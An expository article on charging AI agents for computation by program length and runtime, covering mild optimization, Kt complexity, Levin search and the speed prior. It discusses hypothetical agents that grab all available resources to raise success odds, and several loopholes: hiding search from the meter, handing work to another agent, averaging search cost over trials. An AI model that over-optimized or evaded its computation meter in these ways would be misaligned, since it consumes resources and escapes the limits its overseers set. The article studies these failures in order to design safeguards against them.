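# Charging AI agents for computation by program length and runtime

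## What a computation penalty is for, and what it can be charged on

A computation penalty grows with the amount of computation an AI agent uses. The designer subtracts it from the agent's objective, or builds it into the agent's prior beliefs or its training. Designers hope the penalty will lead the agent to do its task well enough and then stop. Computation can be measured in many ways, including by the electricity or processor hours used. Two more abstract measures, a program's length in bits and the number of steps it runs, come from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that studies how short a program for a given output can be.

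### One pink car

The usual example of the problem comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Someone asks an agent to paint one car pink. The agent's utility, the quantity whose expected value it maximizes, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, so the agent seems to have no reason to continue after the first.

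But suppose that after one coat of paint the agent puts the probability of a pink car at 0.999, because the paint might peel or the camera might be faulty. A second coat and a second camera would raise this to 0.9999, and an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers 0.9999 to 0.999. After that it can post a guard, or paint spare cars as backups. The cap limits how good the outcome can be, but the agent can still make that outcome more probable, and in an uncertain world there is nearly always a little more probability to gain. Arbital describes the limiting case, in which one more unit of energy always buys a slightly better prospect, so the agent uses up all the energy it can reach. Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in alignment, describe an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which spends all its resources on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors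 were working.

The owner of the car wanted mild optimization, which means doing a task well enough and stopping, without searching for extreme ways to do it slightly better. One possible fix is satisficing, which lets the agent carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This permits the mild plan but also the extreme ones, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold. Satisficing therefore works only if the agent happens to come across the easy plans first. Taylor et al. imagine an agent that needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and that plan would be acceptable.

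Penalizing side effects is not enough either. An agent that must keep its impact low may minimize that impact as intensely as it would pursue any other goal, which can cause new problems. Arbital treats low impact and mildness as complements because a flawed measure of impact is more likely to work if the agent does not optimize it very hard.

A mild form of this problem already occurs in robots. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a planner that keeps replacing its route with one it estimates to be a fraction of a percent better, and does not set off in the meantime. The paper suggests replanning only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold and outweighs the loss from switching.

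That remedy penalizes further optimization, and a computation penalty generalizes it. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that looking for a better plan takes computation, so if computation reduces utility, the agent has to weigh the gain from more searching against the utility lost by searching. The agent is still a maximizer, and it stops early because doing so maximizes its utility. Taylor et al. wrote that it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization", and a computation penalty makes the large assumption that computation is a good enough stand-in.

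### The general form

Every version of the proposal has the same shape:

net utility = utility from the task − λ × computation used

Here λ is the penalty per unit of computation. The idea is much older than the worry about pink cars. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. The paper studies an agent that may run simulations before it picks an action, with a fixed penalty for each simulation.

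They prove that the penalty limits how much an agent with the best possible policy computes. On average, the agent performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. The value of perfect information is the amount by which the agent's expected utility would rise if it could learn, without penalty, exactly how each of its actions would turn out. In the car example, the agent already has a 0.999 chance of a utility of 1, so perfect information is worth at most 0.001. With λ at 10^-9 per step, the agent takes at most 0.001 / 10^-9, or a million, further steps on average. With λ at zero, there is no limit.

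A laptop can run a million steps in a fraction of a second, so the bound is a real restraint, but it holds only on average and only if every step carries the same penalty. Hay and colleagues construct a case in which the evidence for and against an action can keep cancelling out, so no fixed limit on the number of simulations holds for every run. If the penalty is based on the logarithm of the runtime, the millionth step adds far less to it than the second.

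The penalty can also be too high. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe someone who wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass on all but simple inputs. An agent with a large λ will also pass, leaving its task undone.

Developers of language models now use penalties of this form in training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) takes the reward for solving a problem and adds λ times a penalty on the length of the model's output, which applies as the output nears its maximum length. For correct answers λ shrinks when the model seldom solves the problem, so that hard problems get more room. The unit of computation here is the token, a word or piece of a word. Tokens are easy to count, but they are specific to one kind of system. Program length and runtime apply to anything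 that computes, and the price of this generality is a longer list of decisions:

1. What to charge: the agent's output, its policy, the program that actually ran, or the model of the world it believes.
2. Which formula to use for combining length and runtime into one cost, or into a probability.
3. How much longer a program must run for the extra time to cost as much as one more bit.
4. On which machine to count the bits and the steps.
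5. How to estimate the cost, given that no program can compute some of these quantities exactly.
6. Where to put the charge: in the agent's objective, its beliefs or its training.
7. How to test whether the charge restrains the agent.

### Programs, bits and steps

A program here is a string of zeros and ones that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can imitate any other computer if its program begins with a suitable description of that computer. The reference machine is the universal machine the designer chooses for measuring programs. *The Limits of Mathematics*, a lecture course, describes one whose programs begin with an expression in the programming language LISP, at eight bits per character, so a 50-character expression takes up 400 bits.

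The length |p| of a program p is the number of bits in it, and its runtime t is the number of steps the reference machine takes to run it. The two are largely unrelated. A loop that counts to 10^20 fits in a line of code but takes at least 10^20 steps, while a program that is mostly a long table may look up one entry and halt.

The machine must also be able to detect where a program ends. In the LISP example, a special character marks the end of the expression. Another convention is to write every bit twice and finish with an unequal pair, so that 101 becomes 11 00 11 01. With either convention, no complete program is the beginning of another, and a set of programs with this property is called prefix-free. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits the idea to Levin, Gács and Chaitin, who introduced it in 1974 and 1975.

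Much of the theory needs the programs to be prefix-free. If each program p gets the weight 2^(-|p|), the weights of all programs in a prefix-free set sum to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality. Without the prefix-free condition, the sum can exceed one, since the weights of the two one-bit strings already add up to one before any longer program is counted. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives a short proof of the inequality. If you toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular program p is 2^(-|p|). No sequence can begin with two different programs from the set, since one of them would then be the beginning of the other. These events therefore exclude one another, so their probabilities sum to at most one. This lets a designer treat the weights as probabilities, or as shares of a fixed time budget.

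Kolmogorov complexity can now be defined exactly. Writing U for the reference machine and U(p) for the output of program p, the definition in Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

or in words, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Runtime does not appear in it.

A program can print a string of one million ones using a loop, whose length is fixed, and the number 1,000,000. Hutter states that the complexity of a whole number n is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant. For a million, the two logarithmic terms add up to about 29 bits. The string is a million bits long, but the string's complexity K is therefore at most 29 bits plus a constant that depends on the reference machine.

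A string of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program has only one output. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. For nearly all the others, the best program is more or less a copy of the string with an instruction to print it.

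### What the penalty counts

Halpern and Pass model an agent as choosing a Turing machine, an idealized computer running a particular program, and let its utility depend on the machine's complexity as well as on the payoff. Complexity might mean the running time on the input at hand, the memory used, the number of states in the machine, or the difficulty of finding the machine. They deliberately leave the choice open, but a designer has to choose because these measures can rank the same machines very differently.

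A penalty of λ × K(output) does not measure how much computation the agent used, although it has the advantage that anyone can inspect the output. Suppose an agent works for 10^20 steps and answers "42". By the bound above, K(42) is at most about ten bits plus a constant, since the shortest program for 42 just prints it. The penalty is therefore tiny, and it is the same for an agent that guessed 42 at once. K(output) is the length of the shortest program that could have produced the output, and the program that did produce it may be far longer.

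A real computation of about this size involved the same number. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, looked for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42, and found −80538738812075974, 80435758145817515 and 12602123297335631. Written in binary with their signs, the three numbers take 171 bits. According to the University of Bristol's *Sum of three cubes for 42 finally solved*, the search took over a million hours of computing on a network of home PCs. At 2.5 billion cycles a second, that is roughly 10^19 cycles. The K of the answer is at most 171 bits plus a small overhead. It may well be lower, because a program that tries triples in order of size until the cubes sum to 42 is quite short, and K doesn't count the program's very long runtime.

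This last point generalizes, and intuition about which plans are "complicated" can mislead here. An agent is itself a program that turns inputs into outputs. Hutter lists the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant, for any computable function f. Let f be the agent and x everything it receives, including any random bits. Then, up to that constant, the K of its output can't exceed the K of the agent plus the K of its input, however long the agent searches and however extreme its plan. Once the output reaches that ceiling, further optimization can't increase a penalty on its K. Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of the runtime to the program length, is also a minimum over programs, so penalizing an output's Kt still leaves a gap between the program that achieves this minimum and the one the agent actually ran.

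Basing the penalty on the length |p| and runtime t of the program that actually ran closes this loophole. If the penalty is 10^-9 per step, then 10^20 steps incur a penalty of 10^11, and no agent whose task is worth 1 will start running them. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that such a utility function lets an agent prefer a faster machine to a slower one even when both give the same output. A penalty based on the output alone cannot produce that preference.

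*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) measures both the minimum cost of a task and the actual cost for agents that edit software. Its motivating example is a request to swap one icon on a personal website for another. A capable agent may reread the icon library and go over the whole project before changing two lines. The paper defines a task's minimum cost as the lowest cost of any course of action that succeeds reliably, and measures waste as (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost. A score of 4 means the actual cost was five times the minimum. On 121 simulated edits, a policy that started small and widened its search only after a failure cut the cost by 85% against the strongest baseline, and every edit still succeeded. A live GPT-4o agent also read more than it needed to, but to a lesser degree. Because an agent cannot lower a task's minimum cost by thinking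 less, a penalty on that minimum would not have reduced any of this waste.

Ordinary reinforcement learning of reasoning models also doesn't account for how much computation an answer takes. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that when the reward depends only on the outcome, a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

A penalty on "the program that ran" must also specify which computation counts as part of that program. If an agent searches for 10^20 steps, finds a short and fast program, and then runs it, a meter attached only to the second program misses nearly all the computation. Halpern and Pass list this difficulty of accounting for the work of finding the machine, which for an AI system may include training. Ideally, the meter would also separate deliberation from execution, because the penalty is meant to discourage excessive planning, and even painting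 a car takes some computation. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* says that the two probably can't be separated cleanly in practice, and that a working penalty would probably fall on all computation and so favor strategies that are simple to carry out as well as quick to find. The meter may also miss any work that the agent hands to a second agent.

A charge can also be placed on the policy, the rule that takes the agent from what it has observed to what it does. Halpern and Pass cite a 1986 model by Rubinstein in which the agent is a simple automaton and is charged for its number of states. Such a charge depends on the rule and not on how long the rule takes to apply. This can work against mild optimization, because "try every plan and take the best" is a very short policy, while a sensible list of what to do in a thousand ordinary situations is a long one.

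The remaining option is to penalize the agent's world-models, the programs it uses to predict its observations and rewards. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to weight each program that fits the observations by 2^(-|p|), so that every additional bit halves the program's initial credibility. A designer can also penalize runtime, which makes the agent doubt worlds that take long to compute. The agent can still deliberate for as long as it likes without penalty, so either penalty can affect how hard it optimizes only by changing what it believes.

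### What the agent gets for free

No agent starts from a blank tape. It has the request, its camera images, some software libraries and perhaps a trained neural network, and the designer has to decide which of these to count as part of the program. Conditional complexity expresses the decision:

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

This is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine starts with y. *Meaningful Information* describes y as written on an extra tape that the machine can read but not alter. The tape's contents don't count toward the program's length.

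The inputs to the task belong in y. A photograph of the car may contain millions of bits of visual noise, and an agent that passes the photograph on should not be penalized for them. If the photograph is in y, the program only has to copy it, which takes a few bits.

The contents of the tape can determine whether a task is worth attempting. In an example from Halpern and Pass, a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits. Without a hint, an agent may have to try all 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion. At a penalty of 10^-9 per try, the total could reach about 1,100, so the agent will leave the safe shut if opening it is worth 1. If y contains the first 20 digits, the conditional complexity of a typical combination falls from about 40 bits to about 20, and the search takes at most 2^20 tries, for a total penalty of at most about 0.001. The agent then opens the safe, although λ and the formula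 are the same as before.

A designer can leave a library's code out of the program length |p| and still count every step the library runs toward the runtime t. A call to a route planner, for example, takes a few characters whether the planner runs for a millisecond or a week. For mild optimization, counting those steps is surely better than leaving them out.

Trained weights are the hardest case. A network with ten billion 16-bit weights is 1.6 × 10^11 bits long. If those bits count as part of the program, they add the same amount to the charge whatever the agent does, so they don't affect its choice between plans. Putting the weights in y removes that constant and leaves a charge that depends on what the agent does with them. But then nothing the network learned in training adds to the length charge. If it learned to plan, a few dozen bits may be enough to start the planner, and only a charge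 on runtime depends on how long it searches.

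## Adding the logarithm of runtime: Kt complexity and Levin search

Exhaustive search has a very short program, so a charge on length alone favors it however long it runs.

A program can solve a sudoku by trying every way of filling in the blank squares until one obeys the rules. This takes a few lines of code, but a puzzle with 50 blanks has 9^50, or about 5 × 10^47, possible fillings. A program that rules out digits the way a person does is longer but finishes almost at once. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) considers which kind of program is shortest for a range of tasks. For sudokus it is exhaustive search, and for adding two numbers it is counting up by one.

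An agent penalized only for program length therefore has a reason to replace a sensible method with brute force, which is roughly the opposite of the penalty's purpose. For a similar reason, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) judge in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that K alone is an inadequate foundation for the theory of computational learning.

### Three ways to count time

Suppose programs A and B solve the same task. A is 12 bits long and searches for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. B is 40 bits long because it contains a better method, and it finishes in 2^10 steps, or 1,024. Real programs are much longer, and their lengths depend on the reference machine, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple. At a billion steps per second, A runs for about 18 minutes and B for about a microsecond. Yet a charge based only on length would be 28 bits lower for A.

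One repair is a hard cap on runtime:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps }

The raised t is a time limit that the designer fixes in advance, usually as a function of the length of x. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) cites Sipser's 1983 work for this measure. A cap is easy to enforce, since the machine can stop the program, but the designer has to know how long the task ought to take. With a cap of 2^20 steps, A can't finish and B is the only candidate. With a cap of 2^40, A finishes just in time and wins again. Time below the cap isn't charged, so an agent allowed a million steps has no reason to stop after a thousand, even if it could.

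Another fix is to add the runtime to the length, |p| + t. This is the general form of the previous section's penalty, with one unit added per step. A's penalty is now about 1.1 trillion and B's is 1,064. B has the lower total, but the total barely reflects length. A 1,000-bit program that looked up the answer in 50 steps would total 1,050 and beat B. Weighting the steps doesn't help much, because no single weight keeps both terms significant when runtimes range from a thousand steps to a trillion. The sum may be fine if the designer only wants to limit steps.

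Levin's repair is to add the logarithm of the runtime:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t : U(p) = x in t steps }

The quantity inside the braces, |p| + log t, is the Kt-cost of the program p. The Kt complexity of x is the lowest Kt-cost of any program that outputs x.

| Charge | Program A | Program B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 12 | 40 | A |
| Length, with a cap of 2^20 steps | not allowed | 40 | B |
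| Length, with a cap of 2^40 steps | 12 | 40 | A |
| Length plus runtime | about 1.1 trillion | 1,064 | B |
| Kt-cost | 12 + 40 = 52 | 40 + 10 = 50 | B |

B's Kt-cost is only two bits lower than A's. A is 28 bits shorter, but it runs about a billion times longer, which adds 30 bits. This penalty is too weak for anyone who wants to penalize a trillion-step search heavily. The logarithm comes from the study of how long it takes to find a program, and was never meant to penalize long searches heavily.

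The idea dates from 1973 and the formula came later. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), a two-page note, mostly deals with what computer scientists now call NP-complete problems. Near the end it states that every search problem of a certain kind has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additional term, but it does not describe the algorithm. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) suggests this omission as one reason the result got little attention. Researchers in Novosibirsk never learned of Levin's algorithm, and one of them, Sazonov, published a different one in 1980. The formula for Kt appears in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984), which grew out of a 1980 technical report. Levin used natural logarithms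 there and measured length in matching units, so the formula is the same up to a change of scale.

### Levin search, phase by phase

Suppose someone has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. They can run both at half speed and take whichever answer comes first, as Hutter describes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone.

Levin search does the same with every program. Infinitely many programs can't all get equal shares, so each program p gets a share equal to 2^(-|p|). Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* allows any probability distribution over programs to set the shares, so a designer can favor the kinds of solution they expect.

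On a machine that runs one program at a time, the search goes in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for at most 2^(i-|p|) steps, including the steps needed to check whether the output solves the problem. If no program succeeds, the search starts phase i + 1 from scratch, with twice as much time for every program.

Suppose a 10-bit program finds the solution in 1,024 steps, including the steps needed to check it. The program is too long to be tried before phase 10. It gets one step in phase 10, and its allowance doubles with each phase until it reaches 2^(20-10) = 1,024 steps in phase 20.

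| Phase | Steps for the 10-bit program | Most steps in the phase, all bit strings | Most steps in the phase, prefix-free programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 | 491,520 | 32,768 |
| 19 | 512 | 9,961,472 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 20,971,520 | 1,048,576 |

The third column assumes that the search treats every string of bits as a program. There are 2^L strings of length L, and in phase i each of them gets 2^(i-L) steps, so each length takes 2^i steps. Phase i covers i lengths, so it takes up to i × 2^i steps. Adding up phases 1 to k gives (k − 1) × 2^(k+1) + 2, which is 39,845,890 for k = 20.

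With prefix-free programs, Kraft's inequality gives a much tighter bound. The weights 2^(-|p|) sum to at most one, so the programs in phase i together take at most 2^i steps, however many different lengths they have. The total for 20 phases is at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,150 steps, about a nineteenth of the bound without the prefix-free restriction.

Starting over in each phase wastes only a limited amount of time, because each phase takes twice as long as the one before, so, as Schmidhuber notes, roughly half of the total goes into the last phase. Starting over also means the search doesn't have to store the state of a huge number of half-finished programs.

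### Where the logarithm comes from

In general, the search reaches a program p in phase k = |p| + log t, rounded up to a whole number, and the total is less than 2^(k+1) steps. If t is a power of two, as in the example, this equals

2 × 2^|p| × t

and otherwise the rounding can at most double it. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the proof, which is due to Solomonoff. There are roughly 2^|p| candidates to try before p turns up, and the search has to be willing to spend about t steps on each.

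The logarithm of 2^|p| × t is |p| + log t, the Kt-cost. Adding one bit to the program doubles the number of candidates, and doubling the runtime doubles the time spent on each. Either change doubles the total search time, so it adds one bit to the Kt-cost.

In 1984, Levin made the same connection starting from Kt complexity. An algorithm can list everything with a Kt complexity of n in time exponential in n, and no measure with this property can be much smaller than Kt. Levin concluded that trying candidates in order of Kt complexity, rather than length, is the fastest way to solve a search problem, up to a constant factor.

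Lu and Oliveira give an example in which search time and Kt determine each other, which is producing a prime number with n binary digits without using randomness. The fastest method known when they wrote takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. It can be described by a fixed program and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so the prime it finds has a Kt complexity of about n/2 plus a small term. Conversely, if somebody showed that there are n-bit primes with a Kt complexity of only n/4, a search in the style of Levin's would find such primes in roughly 2^(n/4) steps, even if nobody knew the short, fast programs that produce them.

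For the two programs above, Levin search would reach B in phase 50, after fewer than 2^51 steps, and A in phase 52, after fewer than 2^53. At a billion steps per second, that would take at most 26 days for B and 104 days for A. B itself runs for a microsecond, which accounts for 10 of its 50 bits. The other 40 account for the search needed to find it.

This partly deals with the agent that searches for 10^20 steps, finds a short, fast program, and has only that program metered. If the program is B, the agent is still charged 40 bits for its length, which represent a search. But 10^20 steps is about 2^66, and B's whole Kt-cost is 50 bits, so the charge is 16 bits too low. The length term charges for a standard search for the program, so an agent that searched less efficiently isn't charged for the extra steps.

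The charge can also be far too high, because Levin search uses no information from a failed program except that it failed. Suppose B consists of two 20-bit halves and the task lets the agent test each half separately. Hernández-Orallo observes that for tasks of this kind, the numbers of candidates add instead of multiplying. The agent has to try about 2^20 + 2^20 = 2^21 halves instead of 2^40 whole programs, so the length of B overstates the difficulty of finding it by about 19 bits.

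Experience has a similar effect. Schmidhuber built a version of Levin search that reuses solutions to earlier tasks. After it learned a simple language task, its search for a solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, was 1,000 times faster. That speedup is equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits. The gap is presumably much wider for a trained agent with a large library, unless the designer measures program length relative to what the agent already has.

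### Problems with a quick check

Levin search has to check whether each proposed answer is correct. The 1973 note therefore covers only problems whose proposed answers are not much longer than the question and can be checked by an algorithm in time polynomial in the question's length. Sudokus qualify because an algorithm can check a finished grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. The checking time is part of t, so an answer that takes longer to check has a higher Kt value.

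Trakhtenbrot adds that the claim of optimality holds only when a solution exists. If there is none, the phases go on forever.

An agent with a goal like the pink car can recognize a plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success if it can quickly compute that chance. Recognizing the best plan would require comparing it with all the others. Kt-cost is therefore more closely linked to search time for an agent that has a threshold to meet than for one that maximizes.

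Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removes the need for a quick check. The algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct, and looks for faster programs that provably do the same thing. It divides its time among three processes:

- A tenth of the time goes to listing proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p is equivalent to the specification and always finishes within a time bound t_p, the pair goes on a list.
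- Another tenth goes to computing the time bounds on the list for the input at hand, with shares that shrink as the programs get longer, as in Levin search.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program that currently has the best time bound. Every so often the algorithm drops this program and starts the best one known by then, with a doubled allowance.

For any program p on which such a proof exists, the total time on an input x is at most

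5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Levin's bound multiplies the runtime by 2^|p|. Hutter's multiplies it by 5.

Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices. As far as Hutter knew, checking a product takes about as long as computing it, so Levin search doesn't help. But the time bound is a simple formula in the size of the matrices, so computing it takes almost no time. If a much faster multiplication method exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of 5 of its runtime on sufficiently large matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method.

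However, the exponential factor has only moved into the constants d_p and c_p. The constant d_p is 40 × 2^(|p|+|t_p|), where |t_p| is the length of the program that computes the time bound. For a 40-bit program with a 20-bit time bound, d_p is about 4.6 × 10^19. The constant c_p is worse, since it grows as two to the power of the length of the proof. Even a very short proof of 500 bits contributes a factor of 2^500, and Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe. If the only available time bound is the runtime itself, computing the bound takes as long as running the program, so d_p multiplies the runtime again.

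Chedid proposes a simpler variant whose stated bound is the runtime times roughly the square of the proof's length, with no large constant added. This bound seems too low, because the variant can't finish writing a proof of length L until it has run for at least 2^L steps. It gives that proof a 2^(-L) share of its running time, just as Levin search does with programs.

Hutter's result limits how a designer can interpret the length term. On a large enough input, the term 5 × t_p dominates, and the logarithm of the total time is then about log t_p plus 2.3 bits, whatever the program's length. Length measures the effort of finding a program only if the search is blind or if the constants are too large for Hutter's algorithm to be practical, as they are at present.

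### From strings to policies

So far the program has had to print one fixed string, but an agent may make random choices, and its environment responds differently each time. Lu and Oliveira describe rKt, a version of Kt for randomized programs, in which the program only has to print the string within t steps with probability at least 2/3. This accounts for the agent's random choices but not for the environment's varying responses.

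Hernández-Orallo replaces the string with a task and the program with a policy π. The purpose was to measure how difficult tasks are, so that people could compare the abilities of animals, humans and machines, but the formula carries over to penalties. Let R(π) be the policy's average score, between 0 and 1, and S(π) the expected number of steps it computes per trial. With a tolerance of ε, the definition is

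Kt(task) = min { |π| + log S(π) : R(π) ≥ 1 − ε }

A penalty would use the Kt-cost |π| + log S(π) of the policy the agent actually follows, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The tolerance strongly affects which policy has the lowest Kt-cost. One of Hernández-Orallo's tasks, borrowed from experiments with dolphins and sea lions, is to pick the panel with fewer dots. A policy can do fairly well without counting, by sampling random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer land on a dot. It scores 0.575 with one point per panel, 0.746 with 10, 0.8495 with 50, and 0.8675 with 100. Many studies accept a success rate of 80%. At that tolerance, 50 points are enough, and going to 100 would add about one bit to the Kt-cost for no benefit. If only length counted, a policy that samples a million points would rate hardly worse than one that samples 50.

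This is a small case of mild optimization. Unlike satisficing, it gives the agent a reason to choose the policy with the lowest Kt complexity among those above the threshold, though that policy may not be the safest.

A policy that waits for a signal might check for it a million times per second or ten times per second. Hernández-Orallo gives the machine a "sleep" instruction and doesn't count the time spent asleep, so the measured runtime includes the checking but not the waiting. A policy that can rewrite itself might also move its code into memory and become very short, so Hernández-Orallo measures the length before the first trial.

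A more serious loophole comes from averaging over trials. Suppose a policy searches for 2^50 steps in its first trial, finds program B, and from then on uses B's 2^10 steps per trial. Over one trial, the runtime term is about 50 bits. Over 2^40 trials, the search averages 2^10 steps per trial, which together with B's own steps makes 2^11, and the runtime term falls to 11 bits. As the number of trials grows, the search adds less and less to the runtime term, and for some tasks the policy with the lowest total charge is to go through every program and keep the best one. Hernández-Orallo addresses this by fixing a limited number of trials. A designer could also charge for the total number of steps, which is 2^51 in this example and would make the runtime term 51 bits.

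There is also the matter of checking. If the scores vary, then one good trial proves little, and a search has to test each policy several times. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of trials needed as

B = z² × variance of the score / (average score − threshold)²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and adds its logarithm to the cost:

|π| + log S(π) + log B

If a 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per trial and always scores 1, four trials are enough to be confident that it meets a threshold of 0.5, and the cost is 10 + log 800 = 19.6 bits. The formula needs some variance, so the estimate includes two invented scores, a 0 and a 1. If the same policy scored only 0.51, it would need 93 trials, and the cost would rise to 24.2 bits.

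In a penalty, this third term gives the agent a reason to clear the threshold by more than it needs to. Doubling the margin above the threshold divides B by four, which lowers the penalty by two bits. This is why the agent applied the second coat of paint. Leaving the term out isn't obviously better, because the agent could then test its work as often as it liked without penalty.

The search can also run forever if the threshold is higher than any policy can reach. For example, an owner might demand a 0.9999 chance of a pink car when no plan offers more than 0.999. Kt then adds one bit to the agent's penalty each time the search doubles in length. Hernández-Orallo proves that the search is finite if the designer supplies the best score that any program can achieve and allows some tolerance below it.

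## The speed prior: turning the cost into a probability

A designer can build a cost into an agent's beliefs instead of subtracting it from the agent's utility. In a prior over programs, each program is a hypothesis about where the agent's observations come from, and has a weight before any observations arrive. A program with a cost of c bits has a weight of 2^(-c). The agent then discards the programs whose output disagrees with its observations and compares the weights of the rest.

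Programs A and B from the previous section can also serve as rival world-models. A is 12 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, while B is 40 bits long and runs for 2^10. Suppose both have printed everything the agent has seen so far, but A predicts that the next bit is a 1 and B predicts a 0. The bit the agent expects next depends on how the prior weighs length against runtime.

### Solomonoff's prior

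Solomonoff's prior ignores runtime. It gives a string x the weight

M(x) = sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains M(x) with a monkey that types random bits into a computer. M(x) is the chance that the monkey types a program for x. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. If A and B were the only programs left, the odds on a 1 would be 2^(-12) to 2^(-40), or about 268 million to one. A runs a billion times longer than B, but runtime doesn't affect these odds.

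This prior is appealing because it is general. Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI* that for any computable probability distribution μ there is a constant c such that M(x) ≥ c × μ(x) for every string x. So if the data come from μ, the probability M assigns to them is never smaller than the true probability by more than a fixed factor, however much data arrives, and M's predictions converge to the correct ones. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that researchers now regularly use the prior to help explain why deep learning works.

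But no program can compute M exactly. If a program has printed nothing for a trillion steps, there is no general way to tell whether it will print x later. Schmidhuber also objected that M can give a high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, which people wouldn't ordinarily call simple.

### Schmidhuber's construction

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) adapts Levin search into an algorithm called FAST. Like Levin search, FAST runs in phases and gives each program p 2^(i-|p|) steps in phase i. But it records all the outputs without checking them against a problem, and it continues through the phases forever.

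FAST produces every computable string as quickly as the fastest program for that string, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the string's length. Listing all strings in order of length would take around 32 billion steps (30 × 2^30) to reach a string of 30 ones. FAST soon gets to a short program that prints ones, and after that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of ones.

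Schmidhuber then assumed that whatever computes the data has limited time, so all the strings that FAST can't produce within n steps should have a total probability proportional to 1/n. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he supports this with the example of an ordinary computer, where most data take microseconds to compute, some take seconds, a few files take hours, and very few take days.

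Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so the 1/n rule suggests making each phase half as probable. That gives Schmidhuber's speed prior:

S(x) = sum over all phases i of 2^(-i) × (sum of 2^(-|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i)

A procedure called GUESS samples from this distribution. It tosses a coin until it gets heads and sets a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then starts running a program that it generates one bit at a time. Whenever the machine needs the next bit, GUESS tosses the coin to choose it and halves the budget. After |p| bits the budget is 2^(i-|p|) steps, the same as FAST allows program p in phase i.

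The 1/n rule makes any particular long computation improbable, but the expected budget is still infinite. The budget is two steps with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on, and each possibility adds one step to the average.

Schmidhuber proposed the prior for predicting the history of the universe, assuming that a program computes that history without true randomness. He predicted, among other things, that the universe has at most a 2^(-n) chance of lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far, and that beta decay, which looks random, follows some fast pseudorandom generator. Determinism is a strong assumption, and the prior has much weaker guarantees without it.

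### Length counts twice

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrite the sum over phases in a form that is much easier to use. Consider one program p that prints x in t steps. It first finishes in phase k, which is |p| + log t rounded up, and it finishes again in every later phase. Its total contribution to S(x) is therefore

2^(-|p|) × (2^(-k) + 2^(-k-1) + 2^(-k-2) + …) = 2^(-|p|) × 2 × 2^(-k)

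Since 2^(-k) is 2^(-|p|)/t, except that rounding up can reduce it by as much as half, the contribution is between one and two times 2^(-2|p|)/t. Adding up all the programs gives, to within a factor of two,

S(x) = sum of 2^(-2|p|)/t over all programs p that print x

For the 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, k is 20. The phases contribute 2^(-30) + 2^(-31) + … = 2^(-29), which is twice the formula's value of 2^(-30).

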